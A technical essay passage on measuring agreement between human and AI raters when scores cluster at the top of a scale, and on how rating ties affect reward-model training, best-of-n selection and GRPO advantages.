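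Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa goes wrong by overestimating chance agreement. In Gwet's model, a rater either knows the right answer or flips a coin, and only the coin flips can produce agreement by chance. We can't observe how many ratings were coin flips, but Gwet reasons that there were probably few if nearly all the scores are the same. His alternative coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement for two categories as

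*p*ₑ = 2*π*(1 − *π*)

where *π* is the two raters' average share of top scores. For the high-scoring set, *π* is 0.915, chance agreement is 0.16 instead of 0.84, and AC1 is 0.85. For the mixed set AC1 is 0.74, the same as kappa. Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of cases were positive. Kappa fell short of the true reliability by 32% to 60%, and AC1 by about 2% at most.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that the "true" reliability in those simulations comes from the same coin-flipping model as AC1, so AC1 naturally comes closest to it. They also point out that AC1 subtracts 2*π*(1 − *π*) from agreement, which is strange because this is the probability that two independent raters with the same share of top scores will disagree. As a result, AC1 can be high even when raters agree only by chance. If two raters each give the top score to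 a random 90% of responses, they agree on 82% of them. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78. If they never both give a lower score to the same response, agreement falls to its minimum of 80%, and AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

Gwet's own example has a similar weakness. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, but they never both rate the same person negative. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers counterintuitive. AC1 is 0.94. Someone who needed to find the negative cases would probably trust pi more than AC1.

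The choice between kappa and AC1 for preference data depends largely on how careless raters behave. Gwet assumes that a careless rater flips a fair coin, which would produce many low scores. On a scale with a ceiling, a hurried worker is more likely to click 7 every time, and two such workers will agree almost perfectly without reading anything. Unlike AC1, kappa corrects for this kind of agreement.

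In the high-scoring set of the 93% example, each rater gives a lower score to eight or nine of the 100 responses, but only about two deserve one. Roughly four out of five lower scores are therefore mistakes, compared with about 7% in the mixed set. The low kappa understates the raters' accuracy, but it correctly indicates that their scores barely separate these responses. This makes it a useful warning for developers, who collect ratings to separate responses.

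Recent papers on AI raters reach opposite conclusions about whether to report kappa when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its labels are heavily skewed, and reports exact agreement, AC1 and PABAK, an adjusted kappa. With two categories, PABAK is twice the exact agreement minus 1, so it is 0.74 for both sets of 100 responses and adds nothing to the 87%. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa because it works well with skewed labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and exact agreement together, which is the safest of the three policies because readers can see where the measures differ.

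The choice between kappa and AC1 can change how a result is described. Many papers describe kappa using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters agreed on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions. Their agreement was "substantial" by kappa (0.630) but "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.885). Vach and Gerke object to applying the bands to AC1, since AC1 is usually higher than kappa.

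Kappa can also be far below exact agreement because the two are calculated on different sets of items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI raters on comparisons from MT-Bench. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Most of this gap probably comes from pairs that people called a tie, which kappa includes and the 84.9% leaves out. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, but they describe the three possible labels (A, B and tie) as balanced. That implies a chance agreement of about 33%, and by the formula 84.9% would then give a kappa of 0.77. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the same model's agreement was 95.6% and its kappa 0.90, close to the 0.91 that the formula gives for two balanced labels.

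### A rater who always gives a 6

Bansal and colleagues measured agreement on ratings with the mean absolute difference. For each of 1,000 responses, they averaged three workers' scores and rounded the result to a whole number to get a reference score. The fourth worker's scores differed from the reference by 1.08 points on average, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 0.9. Bansal and colleagues describe the two figures as close, and a reader might conclude that the model rated at least as well as a person.

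To see what 0.9 is worth, suppose that 40% of the reference scores are 7s, 30% are 6s, 20% are 5s and 10% are 4s. These shares are invented, though they fit a dataset in which most human scores were high. A rater who gives every response a 6 without reading it has a mean absolute difference of

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8

This is smaller than either figure in the experiment. The table compares this rater with two others. One draws scores at random in the same proportions as the reference, and the other ranks the responses correctly but always scores one point too low.

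| | Always gives a 6 | Random scores | Always one point low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Correlation | undefined | 0 | 1.00 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The rater who is always one point low is the only one who can tell good responses from bad ones, but has a larger mean absolute difference than the rater who always gives a 6. Exact agreement and unweighted kappa are even more misleading, since both are lowest for this rater. Correlation and weighted kappa correctly identify this rater as the best. Correlation is undefined for the rater who always gives a 6 because the formula, like the one for standardised scores, divides by the standard deviation of the rater's scores, which is 0.

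The random rater's 1.08 equals the difference that Bansal and colleagues found between people. Different invented shares would have given a different number, so the match doesn't show that the workers scored at random. But when most scores on a scale are high, raters with no skill can produce a difference of only about one point.

The method also favoured GPT-3.5-Turbo, because averaging and rounding move the reference away from the top score and towards the scores the model usually gave. If three workers give a response 7, 7 and 5, the average is 6.33, which rounds to a reference of 6. A fourth worker who gives a 7, like most of the others, is one point off, while a model that gives mostly 5s and 6s has a good chance of matching.

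The comparisons also have a high baseline for agreement. On 500 pairs, the fourth worker scored 62.7% for agreement with the majority of the other three, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60.5%. A match counted as 1, and a case where only one side said "equal" counted as a half. Someone who answered "equal" to everything would therefore score at least 50%, and would reach 60% if the majority's answer was "equal" for a fifth of the pairs. The published averages therefore can't show whether GPT-3.5-Turbo could tell better responses from worse ones. A correlation or a weighted kappa for the same 1,000 responses would have been much more informative.

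Repeating the ratings would not have helped either, because a rater who always gives the same score is perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the same pairs again (a reliability above 0.95), but both also favoured responses in one position, regardless of which response was there.

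### Responses that are too similar

The intraclass correlation (ICC) falls when responses differ less in quality, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose the variance between raters is 0.2 and the error variance is 0.4. If the variance between responses is 1.4, the ICC is 1.4/2.0 = 0.70. If the developer then collects responses from a better model and nearly all of them are good, the variance between responses might drop to 0.2. With the other two variances unchanged, the ICC would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

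Tinsley and Weiss give an example in which three judges score ten counsellors on a nine-point scale, using only 3, 4 and 5. Any two judges differ by 0.8 points on average, but the ICC is −0.07, so the scores show no consistent difference between counsellors. The counsellors may have been alike, or the judges may have used the scale badly. To find out which, Tinsley and Weiss suggest having the same judges score people known to differ widely. For AI responses, a developer could mix in some deliberately poor ones. If the ICC rises sharply, the raters can tell responses of different quality apart, and the original responses were too similar for them to separate.

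The same thing happens to weighted kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts in tax law used five-point scales to rate information that a language model had extracted from Italian court judgments. On one of these scales they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and were never more than a point apart, but weighted kappa was −0.11. Both experts scored 28 legal issues, and these figures would result if both gave a 5 on 22 issues and one gave a 5 and the other a 4 on the remaining six, with four of the 4s coming from one expert and two from the other. In that case, they never gave a 4 to the same issue. The paper relies instead on exact agreement, agreement within one point and AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scores. These measures are reasonable for showing that both experts thought the output was good, but would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted to use the 4s to find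 the weaker extractions.

Li and colleagues tested six AI raters on six test sets, using a 0–5 scale. For the AI responses in MT-Bench, the average AI score differed from the average human score by 0.43 points, or 8.5% of the range, the smallest difference on any set. But MT-Bench also had the lowest intraclass correlation between human and AI scores, at 0.517. The difference in averages alone would suggest that AI raters agreed with people best on MT-Bench, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

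### Pooling easy and hard tasks

A developer can make a low intraclass correlation (ICC) look high by combining different tasks. Suppose responses to simple questions average 6 and responses to difficult ones average 3. Within each task, the variances are the same as in the example with the better model, so the ICC is 0.25. If half the responses come from each task, the three-point gap between the averages adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance between responses, and the pooled ICC is 2.45/3.05 = 0.80. The raters agree that the answers to difficult questions are worse, but they are no better at telling answers apart within a task, which is what the developer needs because preference data usually compare responses to the same prompt.

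Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion". The average score of the six AI raters had a reliability of 0.944 across all 150 items, but 0.632 on MT-Bench alone and 0.573 on news summaries alone. The reliability of the average of the 12 human scores varied much less. It was 0.899 on MT-Bench and 0.930 on the summaries.

These figures are for averages, which are more reliable than single scores. In the ICC formula, averaging *k* raters divides both the variance between raters and the error variance by *k*. On MT-Bench, an ICC of 0.632 for the average of six AI raters therefore implies about 0.22 for a single rater. On the pooled items, 0.944 for six implies about 0.74 for one. A developer who sees only the pooled figure of 0.944 and uses a single AI rater for open-ended answers could get scores with a reliability of about 0.22.

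### What to report

No single coefficient is enough when most scores are high. A report on agreement should give:

- **The distribution of scores for each rater or group of raters.** Without it, nobody can tell whether 87% agreement is impressive.
- **Exact agreement and agreement within one point,** with the number of responses and a note of whether ties or missing scores are included.
- **The mean absolute difference, next to the figure for a rater who always gives the median reference score.** In the example above, that would put 0.8 beside the 0.9.
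- **Weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or an intraclass correlation,** with the exact version. For an ICC, this means saying whether leniency counts as error and whether the figure is for one rater or an average.
- **The four counts for "top" and "not top".** Readers can use them to calculate kappa, AC1 or any other coefficient they prefer.
- **The same figures for each task,** and not only for all tasks together.
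- **Confidence intervals.** Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of points. With a ceiling, the number of responses below the top score matters more than the total, so a developer may need several hundred ratings to include enough of them.

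## Turning ratings into preferences and rewards

A developer can train a reward model to predict ratings directly, or convert the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated of two responses as the better one. The conversion produces no preference when two responses have the same rating, which is common when many responses get the top score.

### How often ratings tie

Suppose raters give 60% of responses a 7, 20% a 6, 10% a 5, 5% a 4, 3% a 3, 1% a 2 and 1% a 1. The probability that two independent ratings match is the sum of the squared shares:

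0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03² + 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.41

If all seven scores were equally common, two ratings would match only 14% of the time. Pairs of 7s account for 0.36 of the 0.41 probability of a tie, or 87% of ties.

Responses to the same prompt usually tie more often than they would if their ratings were independent, because an easy prompt tends to produce several good answers and a hard one several poor ones. In the 2023 experiment, roughly three quarters of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores were 5s and 6s. If those two scores were equally common, independent ratings would tie about 30% of the time, but GPT-3.5-Turbo gave two responses to the same instruction equal scores in 57.4% of pairs.

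Averaging several raters' scores breaks some ties, since the average of three scores can be 6.33 or 6.67 as well as 6 or 7. With the shares in the example, the tie rate stays at 41% if the three raters always give a response the same score, and falls to about 16% if their scores for it are unrelated. But a lower tie rate is an improvement only if the new winners are better, and when the scores are unrelated, the winners are random.

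### Ratings against comparisons

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses, so they could check whether the two agreed. In the tables below, the columns show which response had the higher rating and the rows show the result of the comparison. The human results cover 500 pairs and combine the judgements of three workers.

| People: comparison | Ratings equal | Response 1 rated higher | Response 2 rated higher | Total |
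|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| Response 1 better | 12.4% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| Response 2 better | 15.1% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 37.1% |
| Total | 40.8% | 29.1% | 30.0% | |

The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo cover about 42,000 pairs.

| GPT-3.5-Turbo: comparison | Ratings equal | Response 1 rated higher | Response 2 rated higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 47.1% |
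| Response 1 better | 14.7% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 26.5% |
| Response 2 better | 15.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 26.4% |
| Total | 57.4% | 21.6% | 21.0% | |

The cells where the two methods agree add up to 40.6% for people and 42.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps the two disagreement rates.) Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.11 for people and 0.06 for the model.

In most of the conflicts, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This was true of 76% of the human conflicts and 85% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The ratings favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other in 14.2% of pairs for people and 8.9% for the model. When both methods produced a winner, they favoured the same response 66% of the time for people and 62% for the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

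The meaning of "equal" also depended on the form and the annotator. The workers' comparison form had an "Equally Good/Bad" button marked "Use Sparingly", while their rating form did not discourage equal scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparison prompt had no "equal" option. The researchers asked it to choose twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded "equal" if its choice changed. The 47.1% of its comparisons recorded as "equal" are therefore those in which the order of the responses decided the result.

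The human conflicts partly reflect differences between people, because different workers did the ratings and the comparisons. We can roughly estimate how much this matters with the scoring rule Bansal and colleagues used for agreement between workers, which gives half a point when only one side says "equal". By that rule, human ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, close to the 62.7% found when a fourth worker did the same comparison task as three others. Disagreement was therefore about as high when the task changed as when only the worker did. The task probably still had some effect, because the 63.1% compares two groups of three workers, whose combined judgements should be more stable than one person's.

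Ratings and comparisons conflicted more often when the two responses had similar ratings. When human ratings and comparisons favored the same response, the ratings differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 when they favored different responses. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average differences were 1.22 and 1.12.

Some raters also seem to have judged different qualities when scoring responses than when comparing them. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither response included a blank. The first asked which of the two was better at peeling oranges, and the second told a rambling story about them and then gave away the answer. The first response got scores of 4, 4 and 5, while the second got 2, 1 and 2, mostly for breaking the rules. Yet two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second, and one of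 them found the first "kind of boring in comparison".

Newer models may be more consistent. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings conflicted with its comparisons in 50% of pairs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 58%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

### Scoring both responses together

The conflict between scores given side by side and scores given separately (58%) is almost as large as the conflict between people's separate ratings and their comparisons (59.4%). Raters gave numbers in both scoring tasks, so a conflict can arise even when they don't switch from giving a number to making a choice.

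Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. The separate ratings may instead have been so unstable that a second set would have conflicted with them too. Testing this would require collecting that second set. Comparing the side-by-side scores with the choices would also help, because good agreement between them would make seeing both responses the more likely cause of the conflict.

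Some developers train AI raters to make their ratings and comparisons agree. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a reward of 2 when the rater's comparison matches the order of two reference scores, and 0 when it doesn't. This removes the inconsistency, but the comparisons are only as accurate as the reference scores. If two responses tie because both received the top score, the rater learns to call them equal even if one is better.

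### Training a reward model on each kind of data

Bansal and colleagues trained one kind of reward model on comparisons and another on ratings. Both used the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

For comparisons, the reward model gives each response a number *g*, and σ(*g*ₐ − *g*_b) is its predicted probability that response *a* beats response *b*. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If *a* won, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

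−log σ(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.13 when the winner's is higher by 2. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss.

This loss requires a winner in each comparison, so the researchers dropped the ties. At the rate in the table, that removes 47.1% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 46,500 comparisons and leaves about 24,600. Converting its ratings into comparisons and dropping the ties would remove 57.4%. A developer could keep the ties by setting the target probability to 0.5, which penalises the reward model for giving tied responses different rewards. That makes sense if tied responses are equally good. But if two responses of different quality both get a 7 because the scale ends there, it would teach the model to ignore the difference.

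The regression loss for ratings keeps every response. If *f* is the reward model's number for a response and *a*′ is the rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, the loss is

(σ(*f*) − *a*′)²

Two responses rated 6 train the model to score both at about the same level, but they give it no basis for ranking one above the other.

The paper doesn't give the formula for rescaling. The obvious choice is (rating − 1)/6, which turns a 6 into 0.83 and a 7 into 1. The model outputs 0.83 when the reward *f* is 1.61 and 0.99 when *f* is 4.6, but no finite *f* makes it output 1, the target for a response rated 7.

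This causes less trouble in practice than it might seem to. The push on *f* from a target of 1 is 0.25 when *f* is 0, 0.025 when it is 2 and 0.0006 when it is 4, so training soon has almost no effect. If similar responses sometimes get a 6 and sometimes a 7, the loss is smallest at the average of the two targets, 0.92, which corresponds to a finite *f* of 2.4. Bansal and colleagues also trained only on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings, under 5% of which were 7s. The human ratings would have been a harder test because a large proportion of them were 7s.

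A developer can avoid the infinite target by using (rating − 0.5)/7, which turns a 7 into 0.93, or by leaving out the sigmoid. The regression models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* predict scores from 0 to 4 without a sigmoid. Neither change helps separate responses that share the top score.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

To see which kind of training data worked better, Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B write 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, then used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring one. Human workers judged the selected responses against DaVinci-003's, some by comparison and others by rating.

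By comparison, a randomly chosen Alpaca response had a win rate of 33.9%. Selection by the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. The gains over random choice, in percentage points, were:

| Reward model trained on | Gain when workers compared | Gain when workers rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

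The researchers conclude that each evaluation method favours the model trained on the same kind of data, but the human results support only half of this conclusion. A win rate based on 553 instructions has a margin of error of up to four points, so the 0.7-point gap in the last column could easily be due to chance. The 5.9-point gap in the other column is more convincing, though not overwhelming.

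Ties may explain part of the pattern. Each tie counts as half a win for both sides, so many ties pull every win rate towards 50%. But if ties had shrunk both gains in the same proportion, the model trained on comparisons would still have gained about twice as much as the other. Something else must have contributed, whether chance or a real difference in what the workers valued.

A further test used a smaller reward model, RoBERTa-Large, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. It included a reward model trained on ratings that the researchers had first converted into comparisons, so that it used the same loss as the model trained on real comparisons. These are the win rates against DaVinci-003:

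| Training data | Judged by comparison | Judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings converted into comparisons | 45.0% | 46.0% |

Here the pattern appears in both directions. It is weaker but still present when both reward models use the same loss, which suggests that the judgements themselves differ, not just the loss functions. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training data and the verdicts, so any peculiarity in how it rates or compares would have affected both.

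A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation may overestimate how much the model improved. Evaluating with ratings as well takes more work but shows whether the gain depends on the evaluation method.

### Recording how much better

A graded comparison records which response is better and by how much. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators choose one of two responses, with no option for a tie, and say whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure".

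Meta's reward models were far more accurate when the annotators saw a clear difference between the two responses. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the annotators' preferred response a higher score.

| Annotators' label | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
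| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

In the weakest preference category, the models did little better than chance. Annotators also agreed less often when the responses were similar, so these labels probably contain a lot of guesswork. When annotators have to choose between tied responses, the label is nearly random, but the strength label at least lets the developer identify those choices.

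*HelpSteer2-Preference* also forced a choice, with options of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where 3 meant that the second response was much better. The researchers left out 0 so that annotators would look for small differences. Averaging the annotations still produced ties in 22% of pairs, because the average of answers such as −1, −1 and 1 rounds to 0. The researchers dropped those pairs, along with another 10% in which the annotators disagreed too widely, and kept 7,118.

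Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the original answers to 0.878 for the final data. Much of that rise is automatic, because the researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and then removed the pairs with the most disagreement. The higher value doesn't mean that new annotators would agree this well.

The average preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. However, the people giving preferences had just rated both responses and may have chosen preferences to match their ratings, so the correlation would probably be lower if separate groups gave the ratings and the preferences.

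#### Using the strength in training

Lambert says that most developers reduce graded comparisons to a winner and a loser. Those who keep the strength, *m*, have two main ways to include it. If *d* is the winner's reward minus the loser's, the losses are:

- regular: −log σ(*d*)
- with a margin: −log σ(*d* − *m*)
- scaled: −*m* log σ(*d*)

Suppose the winner is much better, so *m* = 3, but the reward model puts it ahead by only 1. The regular loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. The margin increases the gap needed for a low loss, while scaling has the same effect as including the pair three times in the data. A developer who starts from ratings can use their difference as the margin, so a 5 against a 2 has a margin of 3, as Lambert explains. Two responses that are both rated 7 would have a margin of 0 and no winner.

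*Llama 2* reports that the margin improved the helpfulness model, especially on pairs with a clear difference. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta also filtered out pairs with similar responses.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared the three losses on its own data, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores are average accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 pairs with known winners.

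| Training | Starting from the Llama model | Starting from a reward model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Regular comparison loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparison loss with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled comparison loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A regression model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so ratings and graded comparisons worked about equally well. Using both gave the best result of the three losses, 93.7, but chance alone could shift a score by about a point, so the evidence for combining them is suggestive at best. In early experiments, the researchers tried converting the ratings into comparisons and found the results "comparatively lackluster", which is a reason to collect comparisons directly if the budget allows.

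The two kinds of reward model also score responses on different scales. The regression model's predictions usually fall between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a developer can discard every response with a predicted rating below 3. The best comparison model gave rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the rewards for other responses to the same prompt.

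### When every response gets the same reward

The 2023 experiment used a reward model to choose among finished responses. Many developers now use rewards to train the language model itself, often with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The language model writes a group of, say, eight responses, and each gets a reward *R*. GRPO then calculates

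advantage = (*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In some projects the reward comes straight from an AI rater's score.

If all eight responses get a 7, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Programs normally avoid this by adding a tiny number to the standard deviation, which makes every advantage 0. The ratings then provide no reason to change the model, whether the responses were all perfect or just all above the cut-off for a 7. If each response has a 60% chance of a 7, independently of the others, all eight get one in only 2% of groups. At 90%, this happens in 43% of groups. As the model improves, it therefore learns from a smaller share of its groups.

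*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a reward that combines an AI rater's score for a model's reasoning with a test of whether the reasoning leads to a solution. It proves that if the rater gives every response in a group the same score, the combined reward ranks them by the test alone. The paper adds that this is approximately true when the scores are nearly constant. This approximation holds when the test results differ, but if every response passes, the rewards differ only because of small differences in the rater's scores, which GRPO magnifies.

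Suppose seven responses get a 7 and one gets a 6. The mean is 6.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the 7s have an advantage of 0.38 and the 6 has an advantage of −2.65. If the eighth response had been dangerous and got a 1, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A response that got a 6 but would have got a 7 on another run therefore affects training as much as a dangerous response that got a 1.

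In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in AI agents that plan trips and write research reports. As an agent improved, its attempts became more alike, and the AI rater's scores fell into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the researchers scored one group of attempts repeatedly, the random variation in the scores was about as large as the differences between attempts. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

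When an AI rater uses only a narrow band of scores, the harm comes from exact ties and from noise that doesn't shrink along with the real differences. The narrowing itself is harmless, because shrinking all the scores towards the middle by the same proportion would not change the advantages.

### Replacing scores with comparisons

Several projects in 2026 replaced an AI rater's scores with comparisons between responses in the same group. The best evidence that this recovers lost information comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which studied selecting responses rather than training. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied.

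Landesberg attributes the ties to the small number of possible scores. But if GPT-5 had used all 20 scores equally often, only 5% of pairs would have tied, so it must have been giving similar scores to responses to the same prompt. This fits Landesberg's finding that 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts and only 26% was between responses to the same prompt.

Ties make it harder for a developer to pick the best response. In Landesberg's example, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the rater gives all four the same top score, the developer has to pick one at random and gets an average quality of 0.74. Across the 5,000 prompts, choosing by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21% of the possible gain over random choice.

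Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly:

| Method | Pairs tied | Accuracy, counting a tie as half | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score although the reference labels had a preference. When it compared the responses in these tied pairs directly, it nearly always chose a winner, and it agreed with the reference labels 78.5% of the time. The model could evidently detect differences that its scores did not reflect. The reference labels are only estimates of quality, however, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad response, which raised the overall figures somewhat. When Landesberg tested full sets of comparisons among four responses and took the cost into account, comparison did worse than scoring, both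 for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two AI raters, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, on a simulated moon lander, where the researchers could calculate how well each attempt was going. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, and half of the pairs drawn from its scores tied. When it ranked a group instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied. Flash ranked more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored less accurately, so a better model can be a worse scorer if it puts too many scores at the ends of the scale. For attempts that were almost equally good, every method was close to chance.

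#### The cost of comparing

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group. *RewardAnything* (2025) notes that ten responses make 45 pairs. Its reward model avoids this growth by scoring and ranking all the responses at once. *AffectOmni* (2026) also describes a rater that receives the whole group at once and is prompted to make comparisons before giving scores from 1 to 10.

*ArenaRL* ranks an agent's attempts with a knockout tournament. The agent first produces one attempt with its randomness turned off, and the rater compares every other attempt with that one to get a rough order. The attempts then compete in pairs, arranged so that the strongest don't meet early. For eight attempts, this takes 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, though the rater judges each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Zhang and colleagues report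 that the tournament's ranking was nearly as accurate as comparing every pair, and that agents trained this way outperformed those trained with ordinary GRPO.

Comparing each response only with a fixed reference takes even less computation, and *IRPM* (2026) lists this among the ways to keep computation proportional to the size of the group. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a graded version. An AI rater used nine criteria to place each answer on one of five levels, from "strongly disfavored" to "strongly favored" relative to the reference, and the program converted these levels to rewards between 0 and 1. This worked better than scoring each answer separately, which confined each group to about a quarter of the reward range.

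With five levels, at least two answers in a group of six or more must tie. If the model improves until the rater strongly prefers every answer to the reference, all the rewards will be 1 and the ratings will again hit a ceiling. The developer would then need a better reference, as they would if the top score meant "as good as the reference answer".

Comparing responses with one another avoids that ceiling, since a group can always have a best and a worst. But if eight responses are equally good, a tournament still ranks them from first to eighth, and training treats the ranking as real. A developer can check for this by having the rater rank some groups again with the responses in a different order. If the winners change, the ranking is mostly noise, and skipping those groups would be better than training on them.
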